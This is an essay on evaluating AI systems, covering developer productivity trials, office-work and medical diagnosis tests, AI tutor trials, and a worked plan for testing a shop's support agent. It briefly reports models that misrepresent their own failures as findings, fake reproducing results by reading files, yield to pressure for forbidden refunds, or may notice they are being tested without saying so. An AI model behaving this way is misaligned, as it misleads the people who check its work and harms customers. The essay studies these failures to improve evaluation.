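Most programmers work with an AI tool rather than handing it a task and waiting. They correct it and ignore it when it is wrong, so they care about whether they finish sooner.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of how AI affects real software work. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but after the trial they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

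The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so the slowdown surprised many people, including METR. Both results can be true because an agent can pass the tests on half of a set of tasks and still slow down a developer who knows the code well enough to write a fix faster than they could explain it and check the agent's answer.

METR (2026) then reported on a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in this table means developers finished sooner with AI.

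| Developers | Start | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved any time. METR also doesn't trust them much, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they were holding back some tasks. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked,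 found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The missing tasks can change the result a great deal. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the ones they hold back, and the held-back tasks would take a third of their working hours without AI, the true saving is 20%, four times what the trial would measure. Reweighting the submitted tasks cannot correct this, because the trial has no data on the others.

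METR now thinks AI tools probably speed developers up more in early 2026 than they did a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. That assessment seems right. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, used by 16 people who knew their own projects extremely well, so it is not a general fact about AI.

The average speed-up may also matter less than how much it varies between tasks and developers. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the newer data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit from AI. So the developers had some idea of where the tools would help, and a team that uses AI only on those tasks should do better than the average. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%, although the highest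 of dozens of estimates is probably partly due to luck.

### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

For office and research work, some of the most detailed evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on work its own employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and study design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

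Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, meaning their work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Even so, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece.

A piece of work can meet a high share of the criteria and still be useless. In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet the criteria for clear writing, tidy code and a sensible question even though its main conclusion was false.

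The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The 65% figure probably understates what an employer whose work is mostly data analysis would get from these models, and overstates it for one that mostly needs judgement.

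Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

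Kan and colleagues, meanwhile, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx. Both rankings can be right because they come from different tasks. A buyer would have no reason to prefer either model based on the general index alone. Either of the more specific tests would provide a reason, but it might not apply to the buyer's own work.

The 17-point gap deserves some caution because Epoch's test is small. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the gap varied from task to task. If the November round had about 11 tasks, like the October one, a standard deviation of 20 points would give the average gap a standard error of 6 points, making it statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap would no longer be significant if the standard deviation were 30 points, because the standard error would rise to 9.

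The failures are not conclusive either. A model that fails 11 out of 11 tasks could still meet the standard on as many as 24% of such tasks. The tasks and the marking standards also come from a single organisation, Epoch. A client who only wants a rough chart for an internal meeting might accept work that Epoch would send back.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a harness in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the system was tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 83% of them right, with a standard error of about 2 points, so a small sample is not the problem with this result.

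Generalist doctors got 36% right when they could use books and the internet, and 22% when they couldn't. Elicitation choices therefore affect the human score as well. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of an earlier version of the result, reported that the system diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the rate of doctors working without reference books. In the new study, the system's score is about the same, but it is only 2.3 times that of doctors who can look things up, as doctors normally do.

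Doctors don't normally work alone on cases like these, either. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that such patients usually go to specialists or teams, and the study compared the system with neither. Сизов also writes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's harness added some more. The headline of Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, includes two necessary qualifications, "generalist" and "complex", that Microsoft AI left out of the title of its own announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

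The mix of cases matters here as much as it does in software. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual. The system's lead over the doctors fell from 47 percentage points to 33 on a second set, made up of more typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Most people who see a doctor don't have a rare disease, and a test made up of difficult diagnoses can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose one in someone who is well. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of patients have a certain serious disease, and that a system detects it in 83% of them but also wrongly reports it in 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 495. A hospital would need to know the real rates before letting the system order tests.

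EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish anything about patients' outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

A model can score well when tested alone and still not help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some had help from one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group.

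The trouble was partly that people left out symptoms the model needed, and partly that they didn't always pick out the right suggestion from its reply. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems, presumably because a simulated patient given a full description of a case tends to pass it on.

The models in that trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also acting out situations instead of deciding about their own health. But the trial tested models with people who don't know which symptoms matter, which is how the public would use them. Microsoft's system might do much better with such people, but we can't tell from its 83% result, even though that result comes from a large number of cases.

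### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors from 2026 suggest that even a randomised trial with real users establishes how well a tool works in only one place and for one way of using it.

In Sierra Leone, students used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by their teachers. Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), reports that the students' mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

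*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the site without it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, a drop that would move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

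A reader who saw only one of these trials could conclude that AI tutors work very well, make no difference, or do harm, depending on the trial. Randomisation makes the comparison within each trial fair, because chance decides who gets the tutor. But students in Sierra Leone still differ from undergraduates in America, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

The trials also measured different things. The teachers in Sierra Leone built the tutor into their lessons, while using it was optional for the students in Tennessee, and most didn't. If one student in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain across the school is 0.026, which even a large trial could miss. The Tennessee result is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school makes such a tutor available, but poor evidence of how much a student who uses it will learn. The university trial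 measured final grades, which usually depend on a whole term's coursework and exams, rather than scores on a mathematics test after eight weeks.

The average of the three results would be close to zero and wouldn't describe any of these places. A head teacher in Tennessee considering buying an AI tutor would do better to ask why students in Sierra Leone used theirs. Teacher-led lessons are an obvious possible explanation, but the three trials differ in too many ways to confirm it.

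### When a test makes a useful tool look useless

In nearly all of these comparisons, the test score overstates how well the system does in real work. Some of the same studies also contain errors in the other direction, so the comparisons don't establish that real performance is always worse than the score.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of existing models rose significantly. The earlier scores had therefore understated how many of the tasks those models could solve. METR's merge study used patches from Epoch's runs, apparently from before the upgrade, so the same models may have been capable of writing better patches than some of those the maintainers rejected.

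Blocked websites, low spending limits and a lack of human help can hide useful ability in the same way. Epoch allowed no human help in its office tasks, which is the right rule for deciding whether a model can replace an employee. But an employee working alongside the model would answer its questions and send a cluttered chart back for revision with a two-line comment.

Tests of this kind also lose their easy tasks over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing the task makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but the published average then leaves it out and so understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

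A tool can be well worth having even if nobody could leave it to work alone. Take a fix that a programmer would need 60 minutes to write. The agent's version is right half the time, the programmer can always tell whether it is, and a wrong version is worthless. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average time with the agent is

10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes

so an agent that fails on every second task still saves a third of the programmer's time. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and the programmer would be better off without the agent. In general, the agent saves time when its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the work would take by hand. With a 10-minute check, a success rate of 17% is enough to break even. With a 40-minute check, it takes 67%.

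This may partly explain why AI slowed METR's first group of developers. They could write their own fixes quickly, and code for a large, mature project takes care to review. It also helps explain why Epoch could partly automate its basic charts. Someone who knows the data can see within seconds whether a simple chart is right. But a reviewer would have had to open the records of the failed runs to discover that GPT-6 Astra's finding about other models came from its own output limit.

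## What replication would justify a claim about deployment?

Suppose the shop expands its agent's job from refunds to all support requests. The engineer reports that the agent resolved 9 of 10 requests in a harness built for the test, and the manager asks whether the agent can start answering customers. With only ten requests tested, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A longer test of the same kind would narrow that range, but it would still use only the engineer's own requests, harness and grading.

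Replication means repeating a test to see whether the result holds. Testers can repeat the test exactly, or change the tasks, the people or the conditions. If the result holds after a change, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on what they changed.

| Replication | What changes | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the released code and check the logs | As little as possible | The reported result happened as described |
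| New runs of the same requests | Chance | The agent handles these ten requests consistently |
| Fresh requests, locked harness | The tasks | The agent succeeds at a known rate on requests like these |
| Another team | The people | The result doesn't depend on who built the agent |
| Another harness | The software | The model also does well outside the original harness |
| Reworded requests, altered tools, deliberate faults | The conditions | The success rate survives these particular changes |
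| Field trial | Real customers and staff | The agent works acceptably in this shop, with the supervision used in the trial |
| Checks after an update | The model, harness or environment | The earlier claims still hold |

The list runs roughly from cheap to expensive, so a bad result early can save the shop the cost of a trial with customers.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Before running anything, the shop writes down what it will test, how it will judge the results, and which results would make it stop. Researchers call this pre-registration. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the EU, recommends it for AI evaluations. Under this guidance, testers approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model.

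The shop's population is every support email in English, including vague and angry ones, except legal threats, which go to the manager. A request counts as resolved if a staff member who doesn't know who handled it finds both the reply and the ledger correct. Staff currently resolve about 90% of requests, and the manager will accept up to five percentage points less in return for lower costs, so the agent must resolve at least 85%.

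The plan also fixes the model version, the prompt, the tools and the limits. The model's public name isn't precise enough. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that developers sometimes put a new model behind an old name without announcing it. NAAIMES adds that the same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it.

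The engineer's ten requests can't be part of the main test, because the engineer used them to build the harness. NAAIMES calls reporting results on tuning data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests keeping two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With ten requests, that would leave two or three for the final test, which is far too few. The shop does better to treat all ten as tuning data and collect new requests for the test.

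### Checking the ten requests again

A colleague starts by regrading the saved runs, which should give 9 out of 10 again because no new runs are involved. The colleague also reruns the code and reads all ten logs. If the agent in one of the successes promised a refund that never reached the ledger, the score falls to 8 out of 10, and the process can continue with that figure. The shop would stop if the logs were missing, if the prompt contained answers to the test requests, or if the engineer had helped during the runs without saying so.

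The colleague then runs each request ten more times in a copy of the shop's systems, where no real money moves. An agent with a 70% chance of getting each request right would get at least nine of ten right about 15% of the time, so the original score could easily have been luck. The plan is to stop if fewer than 80 of the 100 new runs succeed. Suppose 86 do. The shop now knows the agent handles these ten requests fairly consistently, but not how it handles others.

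### What logs add, and what they miss

A complete log contains everything the agent received, each step it took, and how the grader scored the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score without logs can't show whether an agent succeeded or failed for the reasons people assume. They collect examples of scores that overstated or understated what agents could do. Some agents that seemed to have reproduced a figure from a scientific paper had read text files instead of running the code. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one set of tasks by 16%.

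Their main case is τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, which they ran with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether failed runs should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

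The two averages imply that, on average, agents passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks all five times, so removing half the tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The manual check is good evidence that the faults were real. But the search covered only failed runs, so it couldn't find tasks where the grader had passed bad work, and the corrected score may be somewhat too high. The shop's colleague should therefore read the logs of successes as well as failures.

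Language models can speed up this reading, but they make many mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and missed two that they considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged nine and missed one. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks, and its verdicts differed from the researchers' on nine of them.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what to look for, making sure the logs contain it, and checking the labels against human judgement on logs that weren't used to write the criteria. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also begins with the purpose of the analysis, and illustrates its method by checking whether a test of 40 hacking challenges had worked as intended. The purpose affects which mistakes matter. Someone searching logs for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, which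 a person can quickly dismiss, but not missed cases.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that all this is expensive by arguing that reading a few logs closely is often worth more than additional runs. That seems right for the shop's ten requests, where another ten runs might repeat a grading error. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that log analysis is sufficient. Logs can't show how often the agent will succeed on other requests or what real customers will do with its replies, and they may omit the model's reasons. NAAIMES warns, for example, that a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this down.

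### Three hundred fresh requests

The shop now freezes the agent and draws 300 requests at random from those that arrive afterward. Near a 90% success rate, 300 independent requests give a margin of error of about 3.4 points. If the agent resolves 270 of them, the interval runs from 86% to 93%, which is above the required 85%.

The plan was to stop if any part of the interval fell below 85%, so the agent needed at least 268 successes. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would fail this test by chance about one time in three. With 600 requests, it would fail only about one time in twenty. If rejecting a good agent would be expensive, the shop should pay for the larger test.

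To measure consistency, the shop runs 60 of the requests five times each, the same number of repeats that Princeton University researchers used in work they described to NIST. The shop plans to stop if fewer than 45 of the 60 succeed all five times. Suppose 49 do. The repeats don't count as extra requests in the success rate.

Severe failures have a separate limit. The shop defines them as paying the wrong person, paying more than the order was worth, or revealing another customer's details. One severe failure in the 300 stops the process, however good the average is. But even if the test finds none, the true rate could still be 1%, or 20 a month at 2,000 requests. The shop therefore also needs limits in the harness, such as the block on oversized refunds.

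If the engineer fixes the agent after a failure, they must test it again on 300 new requests, so small fixes are best made before the freeze.

### What another team needs to know

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their research after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading and still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

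To repeat the shop's result, a second team needs the harness or a full description of it, the model settings, and the budget for each request. It also needs to know how many attempts each request got and which requests were excluded. If each request got three attempts and any success counted, an agent that succeeds only 54% of the time would score about 90%. If the engineer dropped two confusing requests that the agent failed, the original score was 9 out of 12. The team also needs the logs and a record of the cost and any human help. The shop may be unable to publish the logs because they contain customers' personal details, but it can remove names or give the team restricted access.

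Zhang and colleagues propose a seven-part standard form for describing the harness, called a Harness Card. The shop might fill it in like this.

| Part of the card | What it covers | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computer environment, network access, time and step limits | Copy of the shop's systems, no internet, 20 steps |
| Tool | Tools, their instructions, and error messages | Order look-up, refund and email tools; errors reported in plain text |
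| Context | What the model receives and what it loses | Full conversation and policy; no memory between customers |
| Scheduling | When the agent retries, stops or asks for help | One retry for look-ups, none for payments |
| Observability | What the harness records | Every message, tool call and ledger change |
| Verification | Checks on the output | Amount and account compared with the order |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Staff approve refunds above $100 |

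The Scheduling entry alone could explain a difference between two teams' results. If the second team's harness retries payments, it may resolve more requests but also pay some customers twice.

The card describes a harness well but leaves out several things that affect a score. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a broader template that also records the benchmark version, the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the date, the cost and the types of failure. Neither form has a field for the number of setups the testers tried before choosing one. But NAAIMES calls for records of discarded settings, which readers need to judge how much of a high score may come from selection.

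### How much do published papers disclose?

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked twelve well-known benchmark papers for five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each kind 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models, and none identified its software environment precisely enough for a reader to be sure of reproducing it.

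The gap comes from fields other than the harness field, particularly cost and the exact version of the benchmark. The paper attributes part of the gap to the harness field, which applies only to agents. But the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field, more than their overall score, so leaving it out would lower their average to 0.36.

This pilot had one rater and only twelve papers, so the averages don't describe the whole field. The rater's borderline decisions probably matter little, since changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move their average by less than 0.04. A bigger problem is that the rater couldn't open the full text of two of the agent papers and relied on their abstracts and code repositories. The finding about cost is therefore secure for only six of the eight agent papers. The audit also covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them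 years old. It measures only disclosure, so a careful experiment can score badly if its paper leaves out details.

### Another team and another harness

The shop gives its description to a consultant, who sets up the agent without the engineer's help and tests it on another 300 requests. Suppose it resolves 264, or 88%. The two-point difference from the first test could easily be chance. The shop had planned to stop if the difference exceeded about five points, because the agent would then probably depend on something the description left out.

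The consultant also runs the model in a different harness, where it resolves only 74% of support requests. The shop can still deploy its own agent, since it has no plans to use the other harness. But the engineer can no longer say that the model itself resolves nine in ten requests.

To compare models more generally, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses, with the tasks and limits held constant. The cost needn't be high. Their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses, cost about $216 in model use for 1,800 attempts at software problems, or 12 cents an attempt.

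### Changing the conditions on purpose

For the next test, staff reword 100 of the fresh requests without changing their meaning, rename a field in the order records, and make the look-up tool fail one time in five. The shop stops the process if the success rate falls by more than five percentage points under any of these changes. Staff also make the payment service accept a refund without sending a confirmation, a fault that could lead the agent to refund the cracked kettle twice, and the shop stops the process if even one refund is paid twice.

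Some simulated customers should push for refunds that the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues found that, on 13 of the τ-bench tasks that passed their check, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to such pressure about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar pass^5 scores. Both models are old, but newer models with similar success rates could differ in the same way.

Testers have to know how each change affects the right answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test that shuffles the order of information in the context and alters numbers from tools by a few per cent, then counts how often the final output changes. Shuffling makes sense for the support agent, but altering numbers doesn't. If the order record says $42 instead of $40, the correct refund is $42, so an agent that changed its answer would be working properly.

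### A trial with real customers

For the first 500 real requests, about a week's work, the agent proposes each reply and action, and staff must approve each one before it takes effect. The shop records how often staff change or reject a proposal and how long each review takes. The shop stops the trial if staff reject more than 15% of proposals, if they approve a severe mistake, or if reviewing takes longer than doing the work by hand.

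Approval rates can overstate success, because a busy reviewer may accept a plausible answer without checking it. A supervisor therefore handles 50 of the approved requests again without seeing the agent's answers. If staff approved 88% of proposals and the supervisor disagrees with one of the 50 answers, the real success rate is probably nearer 86%, although 50 requests are too few to be sure. A good result at this stage supports using the agent with staff approval, but not letting it act unsupervised.

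The shop then compares the agent with current practice by randomly assigning each customer either to the agent, which can now act within its limits, or to staff. It randomises by customer so that someone who writes three times about one kettle stays in the same group. The agent's results include every customer assigned to it, even those it passes to staff, because otherwise it could improve its score by passing on the difficult cases.

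The main outcome is whether the problem was solved within two weeks without the customer writing again, as judged by someone who doesn't know which group the customer was in. The shop also measures cost, waiting time and severe failures. A questionnaire could pick up complaints that never reach the inbox. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's ARIA pilot, which similarly included field testing and questionnaires for the testers.

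If the agent and the staff are equally good, the shop needs about 565 customers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than five points worse. Showing that it is no more than three points worse would take about 1,570 per group. At 2,000 customers a month, the smaller trial takes about two and a half weeks and the larger one about seven, plus two weeks of follow-up. The shop ends the trial early after a severe failure, and rejects the agent if the results show that it is more than five points worse. If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable differences, the trial is inconclusive, and the shop should keep staff approval while it collects more data.

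A good result justifies a deployment claim only for this shop, these customers and this version of the agent. A trial in October wouldn't show how the agent handles returns after Christmas.

### After the model or the shop changes

Not every update requires starting again, because some of the work doesn't depend on the part that changed.

| What changed | What the shop can keep | What it must redo |
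|---|---|---|
| The model | Staff success rate, test requests, grading rules, limits enforced by unchanged code | Success rate, repeats, severe failures, altered conditions, a short trial with staff approval |
| A prompt or tool | The same | Old and new versions on the same requests, and any faults involving that tool |
| The refund policy | Requests that the policy doesn't affect | The answer key and tests for affected requests |
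| The customers | Results for types of request that still arrive | A new sample of live requests |

When a new model arrives, the shop can run it on the original 300 requests if nobody has used them for tuning. Suppose the old version resolved 270 and the new one resolves 280, fixing 18 failures but failing on 8 requests that used to work. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the improvement isn't certain. Staff should read the eight new failures anyway, because one of them may be severe.

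The old randomised trial doesn't establish that the new version works with customers. If the new version passes the repeated tests and makes kinds of mistake similar to the old version's, a short supervised trial may be enough. A new version that is much more persuasive, or that has new permissions, needs a full trial.

The shop should also check for unannounced changes by grading 100 random live requests each month and investigating if 16 or more failed. If the true success rate is 90%, this check would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate fell to 80%, it would detect the drop in about 87% of months. It would usually miss a drop of two or three percentage points.

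### What official guidance asks for

NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guidance covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft asked NIST to make reliability a main principle of test design, to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to state that a single run can't establish reliable capability.

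The international guidance from July builds on NIST's draft but formally excludes tests of agents, studies of whether AI helps its users, and open-world evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Official advice is therefore much more detailed for automated tests of models than for field trials. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and tracking incidents. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft four-stage method for designing assessments of real-world impact, which may fill part of the gap.

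The EU comes closer to a binding requirement. Its AI Act is law, and a Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks. Developers who sign it commit to valid and reproducible evaluations. Their elicitation must match what a relevant criminal could manage and how the developers expect people to use the model, including an equivalent harness. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

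Signing the Code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, began on 2 August 2026. The Code requires outside evaluation, but the outside team may run different tests, so this isn't quite replication. It also calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life, according to the law firm Kennedys. None of this obliges anyone to check a supplier's claim that its agent resolves 90% of support requests. A shop that wants the claim checked has to require that in the contract or do the check itself.

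### Is it worth the cost and the wait?

At 12 cents a run, all the shop's simulated tests would cost a few hundred dollars in model use. People's time costs more. If grading takes five minutes a request, 300 requests take 25 hours. A small shop may reasonably skip the second harness. An agent that only drafts replies for staff can also go to a supervised trial sooner than one that sends money.

The shop can reduce the cost further by reusing its copy of the order system, its graders and its fault tests for every new model. Smaller buyers could share private test requests through a trade body, provided that no supplier sees them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar public programme, in which NIST tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text.

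Sequential testing can also shorten a test by ending it as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop only needs to distinguish a 90% agent from an 80% one, with a 5% risk of error either way. A test of fixed length takes about 133 requests. The statistician Abraham Wald's method from the 1940s keeps a running total. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure subtracts ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The shop accepts the agent when the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. Twenty-five successes in a row are enough for acceptance, and each failure cancels about six successes. On average, the test takes roughly 72 requests for a 90% agent and 60 for an 80% one.

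The shop has to choose Wald's test before it starts. If it runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Wald's test gives a less precise estimate of the success rate than running 300 requests would, so it suits early stages best.

A supplier may release a new model before the trial ends. If the old version is still available, the shop can finish the trial with it, since an older agent with good evidence may be a better choice than a newer one with none. If the supplier is about to withdraw the old version, the shop should stop the trial and move its tests to the new one. It can keep the requests, the graders and the measurement of its own staff, which required most of the work.

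If the agent would save $3 on each of 2,000 monthly requests, every month of testing costs the shop $6,000 in lost savings. But an agent that twice a month refunded $4,000 for a $40 kettle would lose more than that. The shop can avoid some of the delay by deploying the agent for a limited job while testing continues. For example, the agent could answer questions about delivery dates and pay refunds of up to $20 by itself, with staff approving everything else. At 200 of these refunds a month, the shop could lose at most $4,000 to wrong refunds.

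A limited deployment produces useful evidence only if staff check a random sample of the agent's work, because many customers who get a wrong answer never complain. The shop can then raise the refund limit in steps, checking a new sample each time. A thousand correct answers about delivery dates wouldn't justify raising the limit, since those requests don't test whether the agent can decide who should get a refund.
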